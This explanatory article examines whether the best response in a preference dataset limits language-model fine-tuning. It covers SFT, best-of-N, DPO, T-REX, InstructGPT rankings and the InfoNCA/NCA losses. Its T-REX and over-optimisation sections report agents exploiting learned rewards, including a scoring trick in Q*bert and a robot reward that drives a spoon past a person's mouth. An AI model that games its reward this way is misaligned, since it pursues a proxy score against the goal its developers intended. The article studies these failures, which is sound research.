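# Training language models on sub-optimal responses: does the best response in a preference dataset limit the result?

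## Scored responses, and why most of them are thrown away

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions the way people want. This later phase relies heavily on preference data, which records how people or other AI systems rated different answers to the same prompt. These answers often vary in quality, and developers commonly keep the best one and discard most of the others. They do this on the assumption that the best answer in the data limits what training can achieve. Experiments support that assumption in some settings and contradict it in others, partly because it combines several different claims.

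A *response* is one complete answer by a model to a prompt. The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution $\pi(y|x)$ over all possible responses $y$ to a prompt $x$.

### What a reward dataset holds

In a *reward dataset*, each prompt $x$ comes with several responses and a numerical score for each, written $(y_1, r_1), \dots, (y_K, r_K)$.

UltraFeedback is a widely used open example. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (*ULTRAFEEDBACK*, 2024) took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. To get a wide spread of quality, they drew four models at random for each prompt and collected one response from each. The pool had 17 models, from OpenAI's GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. It included models of several sizes from the same family, so that a recognisable writing style would not become a proxy for a good or bad answer.

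GPT-4 then scored the resulting 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It followed a written standard for each score and compared all four responses to a prompt at once, which kept its scoring consistent across them. In a separate pass, it wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall rating.

Scoring responses also takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* that $K$ responses need $K$ scores but $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons. Four responses need four scores or six comparisons, and thirty need thirty scores or 435 comparisons.

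For example, the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue" might have four responses, scored 9, 7, 6 and 3 out of 10. The response scored 9 is correct and uses words a child knows. The one scored 7 is correct but uses the phrase "Rayleigh scattering" without explaining it. The one scored 6 gets the physics right but then digresses into sunsets and rainbows. The one scored 3 wrongly claims that the sky reflects the sea. The responses scored 7, 6 and 3 are *sub-optimal responses*, which means only that another response to the same prompt scored higher, so a sub-optimal response can still be a decent answer.

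### Copying the best response

The simplest way to use such data is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given responses by raising their likelihood. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and the average runs over the prompts and responses in the training set. The loss falls as the policy gives those responses more probability. It contains no scores, and no term that pushes any particular response down.

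Selecting the best response makes sense for SFT, which only imitates its training data. SFT on all four sky responses would steer the policy towards a mixture with an average score of 6.25, while SFT on the top response alone steers it towards a score of 9. Best-only SFT therefore keeps one response out of four and discards the other three, along with the information that they were worse.

Developers can produce scores where none exist. *Best-of-N* sampling draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores usually come from a *reward model*, which is trained to score responses using human or AI comparisons, or sometimes whole rankings. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) sampled several responses per prompt from the current model, fine-tuned it on the top-scored response to each prompt, then repeated the process with the improved model. They wanted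 fresh samples because a fixed dataset would need to contain the responses an ideal policy gives in order to match that policy, and the space of possible responses is far too large for anyone to collect them in advance.

In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) had a model generate many translations of each sentence, then fine-tuned it on all those that scored above a threshold, rather than only the best one. They raised the threshold in steps. On a German-to-English benchmark, supervised training reached an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. Adding the model's own translations without filtering raised this to 71.9. Four rounds of filtering on the same batch of samples raised it to 77.8, and a second batch with three more rounds raised it to 83.1. Most of the gain came from filtering, although the reward model used to choose the training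 data also scored the results. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplified ReST for mathematics and code by replacing the graded score with a binary one.

Meta used best-of-N filtering on its Llama chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes the top-scored sample for each prompt as the "new gold standard" for fine-tuning, and treats the gap between the maximum and median reward as the potential gain. That gap widens with more samples because the maximum rises while the median stays the same. When Meta trained one version of the model only on top samples from the previous version, it became worse at writing rhyming poems, so Meta brought back top samples from all the earlier rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta usually sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt, so 9 to 29 went unused for each one that entered the fine-tuning data.

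### The objective behind preference training

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) makes some use of a worse response. It trains on *preference pairs*: two responses to one prompt, with the labels *chosen* for the better and *rejected* for the worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from an objective that reinforcement learning methods for language models already used:

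$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The objective is to find the policy whose responses earn the highest average reward, minus a penalty for straying from the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model as it stood before preference training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as the policy puts probability where the reference policy put little. The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on the kind of responses it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can drift to responses whose scores are meaningless, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

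This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\alpha\big).$$

The solution multiplies the probability that the reference policy gives each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. If the reference policy produced only the four responses to the sky prompt, each equally often, the solution with $\alpha = 2$ would give the response scored 9 a probability of 61%, and the others 22%, 14% and 3%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the top response would get 98%. The ideal policy under this objective therefore uses every score, though it gets closer to producing only the best response as the penalty approaches zero.

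No one can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it. Turning the solution inside out expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \alpha \log Z(x).$$

They then assumed the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels in the subtraction. What remains is a loss over chosen responses $y_w$ and rejected responses $y_l$:

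$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(f(y_w) - f(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad f(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ plays the same role as $\alpha$ above. The loss measures how much more likely each response has become than it was under the reference policy, and training widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected one. Each update pushes the likelihood of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, and the update is larger where the policy still ranks the pair the wrong way round. The downward push is called the *negative gradient*. The loss depends only on the gap, so it can keep falling even while the chosen response becomes less likely.

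Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, sort training methods by whether they lower the likelihood of some responses (a *negative gradient*) and whether they use responses sampled from the model under training (*on-policy data*). SFT on chosen responses does neither. ReST and repeated best-of-N filtering use on-policy data but only raise likelihoods. Standard DPO has a negative gradient but uses a fixed dataset.

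### From four scores to one pair

DPO trains on pairs of responses, but UltraFeedback has four scored responses per prompt. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) made a pair for each prompt by labelling the response with the highest mean score as chosen and one of the other three, picked at random, as rejected. They picked at random instead of using the lowest-scored response to make the pairs more diverse and the training task harder. They discarded the other two responses and all the scores. Many others have since adopted this method.

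In the sky example, the response scored 9 is always chosen, and the rejected response is the 7, the 6 or the 3 with equal probability. Pairing the 9 with the 3 contrasts correct physics with wrong physics, while pairing it with the 7 contrasts plain words with jargon. The DPO loss does not use the *quality gap*, which is the difference between the two scores. Whether the gap is six points or two, the responses are labelled only as chosen and rejected.

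| What training keeps of the sky prompt | Responses | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward dataset | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Zephyr-style pair | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Best-only SFT | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Over the whole of UltraFeedback this comes to about 64,000 pairs, where Cui and colleagues count 340,025. Roughly 128,000 responses go unused.

The recipe still worked well. Zephyr-7B, which started from Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test on which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, ten times the size, scored 6.86. Tunstall and colleagues also tested what the rejected response adds. After a first round of SFT on ordinary dialogues, their model scored 6.64. One more epoch (one pass through the data) of SFT on the top-ranked UltraFeedback responses lowered the score to 6.19, while one epoch of DPO on the pairs instead raised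 it to 7.00. Both runs used the same top-ranked responses, but the model improved only when training contrasted each with a random worse one.

This evidence is limited. GPT-4 both scored the training data and graded the test. On a second benchmark, AlpacaEval, the win rate rose only from 85.65% to 86.07%, well within the margin of error. The drop after extra SFT was clearer on this benchmark, where the win rate fell to 78.54%.

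The reduction also fixes one definition of "best". *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with the chosen and rejected labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but one trained for safety agreed on only 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Any limit set by the best response is therefore a limit on the qualities the scorer rewards.

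Pairs are still the most common format for preference data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the data can also hold rankings, ratings or critiques, and attributes the continued use of pairs to their simplicity and their fit with choice models such as Bradley–Terry. Some newer pipelines discard fewer responses. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps up to four pairs per prompt, choosing those with the widest score gaps, and uses no response more than twice. *Ada-RS* (2026) accepts pairs at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the gap shrinks below the widest one available. Either rule can admit a pair that leaves out the best response, such as the 7 over the 3. Both still use the scores only to select pairs, and then train on just the "preferred" and "rejected" labels.

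### One assumption, three claims

Chen and colleagues gave the reasoning behind this practice its clearest statement. Builders of preference data always include the top response, they wrote, on the assumption that "the dataset's best-performing response determines the upper limit of alignment performance". The wording is theirs, and they attribute the assumption to the field at large; Tunstall and colleagues explain their random choice of rejected response but offer no argument for always choosing the top one. Three claims are easy to run together under that sentence:

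- Claim A: only the best response to each prompt is useful for training.
- Claim B: the trained policy cannot surpass the best response in its data. This is the *ceiling claim* proper.
- Claim C: the trained policy cannot surpass what it could already sample before training.

Claim A is close to true for SFT. Training on a response scored 3 teaches the policy to repeat its false claim that the sky reflects the sea, and in the German translation results, a model gained little from training on its own unfiltered output. Tajwar and colleagues add that plain supervised methods can be enough if the reference policy is already likely to give the high-reward responses. The case for Claim A is weaker for methods that can also make a response less likely, because they can use the response scored 3 as an example of what to avoid.

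Copying is one reason to think that the best response in a dataset limits the result, since a perfect copy of a response scored 9 also scores 9. There is other support for the claim. Tunstall and colleagues cite earlier work in which small models trained on a stronger model's output failed to reach that model's level. Gulcehre and colleagues say that the quality of a policy learned from a fixed dataset inevitably depends on that dataset. They list avoiding this restriction as an advantage of ReST, which keeps sampling new data from an improved policy. With best-of-200 selection added at the end, their model outscored the human reference translations it had started from. But its training data by then included the new samples, and the same reward model both selected the best outputs and scored them, so this result is weak evidence about what happens when the dataset stays fixed.

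The KL-penalised objective contains no such ceiling. Its solution covers every response that the reference policy can produce, including those absent from the dataset. If a fifth explanation of the blue sky, absent from the data, deserved a 10 and the reference policy gave it as often as the 9, then with $\alpha = 2$ the ideal policy would give it about 1.65 times the probability of the 9. Real training may not find that response, because doing so depends on inferring, from comparisons among the responses in the dataset, what would make an unseen response even better. The dispute over the ceiling claim is mostly about how far beyond the dataset that inference remains reliable.

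Claim C follows from the same formula, because the reference policy's probability is a factor in it. If a response has zero probability under the reference policy, its probability stays zero whatever its reward. Dong and colleagues note that a KL penalty of this form keeps the updated model from giving any response that was impossible for the initial one. Taken literally, this rules out almost nothing, since a language model gives nearly every string some tiny probability. It is more useful to test whether training produces good responses that the initial model would not have found in any practical number of tries.

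Claims B and C can fail separately. A small model trained on GPT-4's responses may learn to write answers it would practically never have sampled before and still fall short of GPT-4, in which case Claim C fails and Claim B holds. A strong model trained on the output of weaker ones may end up writing better responses than any in its data without going beyond the range of answers it could already produce, in which case Claim B fails instead.

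Claim A can also be false while Claim B is true. Suppose a policy averages 5 on prompts like the sky question, best-only SFT raises it to 6.5, and training on all four responses raises it to 7.5. The sub-optimal responses helped, but the policy is still well short of 9. Chen and colleagues took the gains from extra sub-optimal responses on UltraFeedback as contradicting the assumption in general, but such gains refute only Claim A. To refute the ceiling claim, an experiment has to show that the trained policy outperforms the best responses in its data.

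## Learning a reward from the whole ranking: T-REX and InstructGPT

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment of this kind on video games and simulated robots rather than language models. They started with demonstrations (recordings of an agent attempting a task), all of which were poor. They ranked all the recordings, trained a neural network to reproduce the ranking, and used that network as the reward for a new agent, instead of copying the best recording. They called the method T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation).

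### Fitting a reward to poor demonstrations

A demonstration $\tau$ is a sequence of states $s$, such as the successive frames of a game. The network gives each state a reward $\hat r_\theta(s)$, and the sum over the states is the demonstration's predicted return, $\hat J_\theta(\tau)$. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log \sigma\big(\hat J_\theta(\tau_j) - \hat J_\theta(\tau_i)\big),$$

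where $\tau_i \prec \tau_j$ means that $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with predicted returns in place of the rewards of two responses. A new agent then learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of reward, to collect as much of $\hat r_\theta$ as it can. It never copies a demonstration.

Brown and colleagues used 12 recordings of a partly trained agent for each of eight Atari games, which gives 66 possible comparisons per game. To get more training data, they took short clips from pairs of recordings and labelled the clip from the better recording as better. This gave 6,000 pairs of clips for most games. They also masked the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network could not use them.

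To reproduce the ranking, the network has to find something that increases from the worse recordings to the better ones. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the network gave most weight to the remaining bricks. An agent that clears more bricks than the player in any recording will therefore keep earning more predicted reward, and its real score will rise too. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved.

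The table compares T-REX with behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), which learns to copy the demonstrated behaviour and is the closest counterpart to SFT here.

| Game | Best demonstration | Imitation (BCO) | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2.0 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,345.8 |
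| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,032.5 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and scored more than twice as high as that demonstration in four. Imitation scored below the average demonstration in all eight. Training BCO on only the best few demonstrations did not help, probably because that left too little data to learn from.

The robot tasks, in which a simulated body has to move forward as fast as possible, gave similar results. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, T-REX learned from the nine worst recordings, the best of which covered a distance of 12.52. Imitating that recording gave 7.71, while T-REX reached 46.90, still far below the 199.11 of an agent trained on the true reward. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, T-REX raised the distance from 3.70 to 15.13, close to the 15.94 that the true reward gave.

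These results contradict the ceiling claim, at least for tasks where an agent can practise freely and the learned reward stays accurate beyond the demonstrations. The reward did not always stay accurate. T-REX scored no points in Hero, a maze game with several objectives. With the better of two sets of recordings for Ant, a four-legged robot, it covered a distance of 7.34, against 54.64 for the best recording. The large win in Q*bert is weaker evidence than it looks, because the learned reward tracked the true score poorly and the agent had found a repeatable trick for scoring points that appeared in no demonstration. The Atari figures also come from the best of three training runs.

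T-REX did not need very accurate rankings. Brown and colleagues replaced the true rankings with judgements from crowd workers, who agreed with the true order on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games.

### What the lower ranks add

In a follow-up, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, worked out when this should succeed. For a learned reward that is a weighted sum of features, the trained policy is certain to beat the average demonstration if

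$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the gap in true return between the optimal policy and the average demonstration. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the trained policy's behaviour is from optimal behaviour, $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and $\gamma$ is a number below one that discounts later rewards. Poor demonstrations make the condition easier to meet because they leave more room for improvement, as long as the reward learned from them is still accurate.

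They also proved that a ranking can determine the reward more precisely than knowledge of the best behaviour alone. A reward function can correctly score the best behaviour highest but give a decent alternative and a terrible one the same score. Ranking the decent one above the terrible one rules out that function. If the comparisons were random, each would on average halve the set of remaining reward functions, so seven would eliminate about 99% of them. Real comparisons are not random in this sense, so the figure is only a guide.

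The responses to the sky prompt show why this matters for language. Suppose that every comparison includes the best response, as in Zephyr-style pairs: 9 over 7, 9 over 6 and 9 over 3. These labels show that jargon, digressions and false physics all make an answer worse, but not which is the most serious. The policy may write two new explanations, one correct but full of jargon and the other in plain words but false. A reward model trained on only those three labels has no clear basis for choosing between them. Adding the comparisons of 7 over 6 and 6 over 3 provides one, because they show that jargon is a less serious fault than digression, and digression a less serious fault than a false claim.

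### InstructGPT's rankings

OpenAI used the same two steps for language models, fitting a reward to rankings and then optimising a policy on it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses that hired labellers wrote for about 13,000 prompts. For each of another 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked four to nine responses, most of them written by the fine-tuned model.

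A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons. Eight involve the best response, and the other 28 each compare two sub-optimal ones. Ouyang and colleagues trained on all 36.

At first they shuffled the comparisons from every prompt together, and the reward model overfitted (learned its training examples too closely) within a single pass through the data. Each of the $K$ responses to a prompt occurs in $K-1$ comparisons, so one pass could train on the same text up to eight times. They solved this by putting all the comparisons for a prompt into a single training example, with the loss

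$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of comparisons, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the better and worse response in each. The model then had to process each response only once, and it predicted preferences on new data much more accurately.

Splitting a ranking into pairs loses a little information. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares this method with fitting the probability of the whole ranking at once. It proves that both methods converge on the true reward when that reward is a weighted sum of known features, but that fitting the whole ranking needs less data for the same precision.

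In the last stage, the policy generated new responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) raised the likelihood of those that scored well. A KL penalty kept the policy near the fine-tuned model. The ranked responses influenced this stage only through the reward model, which had to score text that no labeller had seen.

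Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of the SFT model of the same size 73.4% of the time, so the rankings and PPO together added a good deal to what the model had learned by copying human-written responses. The comparison is with another trained model rather than with the top-ranked response to each prompt, so it does not directly test the ceiling claim. It also does not show how much of the gain came from the lower-ranked responses and how much from the extra prompts and fresh samples.

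### How many candidates to compare

Ranking many responses is expensive, so a common shortcut is to sample $N$ candidates, then label the best as chosen and either a random one or the worst as rejected. A larger $N$ gives a better chosen response, but *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that increasing $N$ also has a drawback.

They analyse a simplified version in which the rejected response is a separate random draw. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the model's responses that score no higher than $y$. The *margin*, which is the difference that an ideally trained reward model would put between a better response $y$ and a worse one $y'$, is

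$$\Delta(y,y') = N \log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')} + \text{a bounded term}.$$

The margin grows in proportion to $N$, and a wide margin lets the reward model order two responses correctly despite some error in its estimates. But a larger $N$ also weakens *connectivity*, which measures how well the comparisons in the data cover those the reward model will later face. As $N$ grows, nearly every comparison includes one of the very best responses. Both responses in a pair can be below the median only if all $N$ candidates are, which happens for one pair in four when $N = 2$, one in 16 when $N = 4$, and one in 65,536 when $N = 16$.

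Pukdee and colleagues draw two design rules from this. The first is to use a large $N$ when preference labels are scarce, and a small $N$ when they are cheap, using the saved computation for more pairs. The second is to adjust the mix of candidates so that many fall between the responses that are most important for the reward model to tell apart. For safety, that means including many mediocre but harmless responses, which fall between harmful and good ones.

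In a synthetic test of the first rule, large $N$ did better with little data, but from 8,192 pairs upwards $N = 2$ did at least as well, and with 131,072 pairs it beat $N = 8$ by up to ten percentage points. For responses that Llama 3.1 8B wrote to UltraFeedback prompts, small $N$ caught up with large $N$ but never beat it. Using 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$ gave the same accuracy as 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ and required half as many generated responses. The harm from weak connectivity therefore has clear support only in the synthetic data.

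They tested the second rule by varying how often responses of different quality appeared among four candidates. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses improved the reward model's accuracy the most, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. Adding high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy on grade-school mathematics and UltraFeedback. These results count against Claim A, because they show that better responses do not always make better data for training a reward model. All these tests measure how accurately the reward model orders responses, and Pukdee and colleagues leave open the effect on a policy trained with it.

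### Where extrapolation fails

A policy trained on a learned reward will exploit the reward's errors as readily as its accurate scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's comparisons, then optimised against them. The gold score rose at first and then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising, a pattern called *over-optimisation*.

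With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-N, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline was gentler, and more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

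Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length stops helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for rewards based on written criteria. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) makes a similar criticism of T-REX, whose reward stays fixed while the agent reaches states that no demonstration covered.

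High accuracy on held-out comparisons does not rule this out. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained rewards for simulated robots on more than 52,000 comparisons. In an itch-scratching task, the learned reward ordered 92.8% of test pairs correctly, but a policy trained on it succeeded only 1.3% of the time, compared with 97.0% for a policy trained on the true reward. In almost all the recordings of a feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward favoured moving it further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the person's head.

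Errors near the top of the quality range may matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculated how errors at different levels of quality affect the ideal KL-penalised policy. Because that policy weights responses exponentially by reward, a reward that ordered only the top 10% of responses correctly came close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence. In the paper's experiments, an AI model wrote grading criteria by comparing two responses to each prompt, and another model then trained on those criteria. On health questions, the trained model won 26.5% of comparisons against a stronger model when the criteria came from pairs of excellent responses, and 22.4% when they came from pairs of good ones.

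This weakens the case for carefully ranking the middle responses, but it does not restore Claim A, because the worse of two excellent responses is still sub-optimal. The calculation also depends on the reward model scoring every misordered response below the top ones, which it can learn only from comparisons with weaker responses.

More comparison data raises the gain achievable with a learned reward only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then used them to select among up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. The greatest achievable gain in gold reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Taken literally, this formula implies that going from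 a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%, and that a policy should move further from its reference only as $\log M$ grows. Their measurements fit plain $\log M$ almost as well, but clearly rule out linear growth in $M$.

The theory behind this law includes a version of the ceiling claim. Aouad and colleagues assume that each response's quality is independent of every other's, so comparisons provide no information about responses outside the data. Under that assumption, no policy can do better on average than picking the best response among those compared. T-REX exceeded this limit in Breakout because clearing bricks was good in the recordings and remained good in play that went beyond them. The reward models that Aouad and colleagues trained also had to rely on features shared across responses, since they scored responses to prompts that were not in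 their training data.

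## UltraFeedback with two, three and four responses: the InfoNCA and NCA experiment

T-REX and InstructGPT both used a separate reward model to learn from worse examples. Chen and colleagues instead trained a language model directly on scored responses. They always included the best UltraFeedback response to each prompt and varied the number of worse ones.

DPO takes only two responses at a time, so the experiment needed a loss that could take any number $K$. It used two, both derived from noise contrastive estimation, an older statistical technique that trains a model to tell real data from artificial noise. *InfoNCA* compares the responses to a prompt with one another, while *NCA* (noise contrastive alignment) treats each response separately.

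### InfoNCA as a guessing game

Imagine $K$ responses to one prompt. One comes from $\pi^*$, the ideal policy under the KL-penalised objective, and the other $K-1$ come from the reference policy. The task is to guess which one came from $\pi^*$, and at the outset each is equally likely. If it is response $i$, the probability of getting this particular set is

$$\pi^*(y_i|x)\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j|x) \;=\; \frac{\pi^*(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)}\prod_{j=1}^{K}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j|x).$$

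The product on the right is the same for every $i$. By Bayes' rule, the chance that response $i$ came from $\pi^*$ is therefore proportional to the ratio in front of the product. The formula for the ideal policy gives that ratio as $\exp(r_i/\alpha)/Z(x)$, and $Z(x)$ cancels, as it did in the derivation of DPO. The correct probabilities are

$$q_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j/\alpha}}.$$

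This calculation, called a *softmax*, turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. Chen and colleagues call these probabilities *soft labels* because the total can be split among several responses instead of all going to a single right answer.

The policy under training implies a guess of its own. Let $f_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)}$, the same quantity that DPO compares between the chosen and the rejected response. Putting the trained policy in place of the ideal one gives the predicted probabilities $p_i = e^{f_i}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$. The InfoNCA loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities, which is smallest when they match:

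$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i \log p_i.$$

They match when $f_i - f_j = (r_i - r_j)/\alpha$ for every pair of responses. InfoNCA can therefore use the quality gap, which DPO ignores. With $\alpha = 1$, the $f$ of the sky response scored 9 should end up 2 above that of the response scored 7 and 6 above that of the response scored 3.

DPO is a special case. With two responses and $\alpha$ approaching zero, the label of the better response goes to 1 and that of the worse one to 0, which leaves

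$$-\log\frac{e^{f_w}}{e^{f_w}+e^{f_l}} = -\log\sigma(f_w - f_l).$$

The target gap $(r_w - r_l)/\alpha$ becomes infinite at the same time, so the DPO loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets.

Chen and colleagues prove that InfoNCA leads to the ideal policy, given unlimited data, a flexible enough model, and responses written by the reference policy. Other models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, so the theorem does not guarantee the experiment's outcome. The theory still gives a reason to use more responses per prompt, because the loss estimates $Z(x)$ from the $K$ available scores, and the estimate improves as $K$ grows.

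### What the labels do to four responses

A training step moves each $f_i$ in the direction $q_i - p_i$. Training starts from the reference policy, where every $f_i$ is zero and each of four responses has a predicted probability $p_i$ of 1/4. The direction and strength of a response's first push are therefore given by its label $q_i$ minus 1/4, which the table shows for the four sky responses.

| Score | Label, α = 1 | First push | Label, α = 3 | First push | Label, α → 0 | First push |
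|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.84 | +0.59 | 0.50 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 7 | 0.11 | −0.14 | 0.25 | +0.005 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 0.04 | −0.21 | 0.18 | −0.07 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.002 | −0.25 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0 | −0.25 |

At $\alpha = 3$, the loss barely affects the correct but jargon-heavy response scored 7 and pushes hardest against the one with the false physics. At $\alpha = 1$, it also pushes down the response scored 7, but only about half as hard as the one scored 3. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, it pushes all three sub-optimal responses down equally, whether the flaw is jargon or a false claim.

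The experiment was close to this last case. Chen and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.01$ by default, with scores on a ten-point scale. At that setting, a lead of half a point makes the better response's label $e^{50}$ times the worse one's. The labels are therefore effectively 1, 0, 0 and 0 unless two responses tie for first place. Training then depends only on which response is best, not on the scores or on how the other three rank.

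Chen and colleagues conclude that reward information is useful and that developers should not discard it, and attribute InfoNCA's advantage to using everything in the dataset. At the default setting, though, InfoNCA uses every response but almost none of the scores. Chen and colleagues also tried values of $\alpha$ up to 3.33, at which it would have used the scores, but small values tended to do better on benchmarks that measure only response quality. So the experiment mostly tests whether extra negative examples help, and provides less evidence about the value of a full ranking.

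### NCA and absolute likelihood

Adding the same amount to every $f_i$ leaves the InfoNCA loss unchanged, so training can make all four sky responses less likely, provided that the best one's likelihood falls least.

NCA removes this freedom. Suppose that a single response came from either the ideal policy or the reference policy, with equal probability. The chance that it came from the ideal policy is $\pi^*/(\pi^* + \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the trained policy turns this into $\sigma(f)$, and fitting that prediction to the correct probability gives

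$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\, q_i \log\sigma(f_i) + \tfrac{1}{K}\log\sigma(-f_i)\Big].$$

The first term raises each response in proportion to its label, and the second lowers every response with equal weight. At the start of training, the net pushes are exactly half of those in the table, so NCA and InfoNCA start in the same direction. The two terms of the NCA loss balance when $e^{f_i} = Kq_i$, which gives each response a fixed target, whereas InfoNCA sets only the differences between responses.

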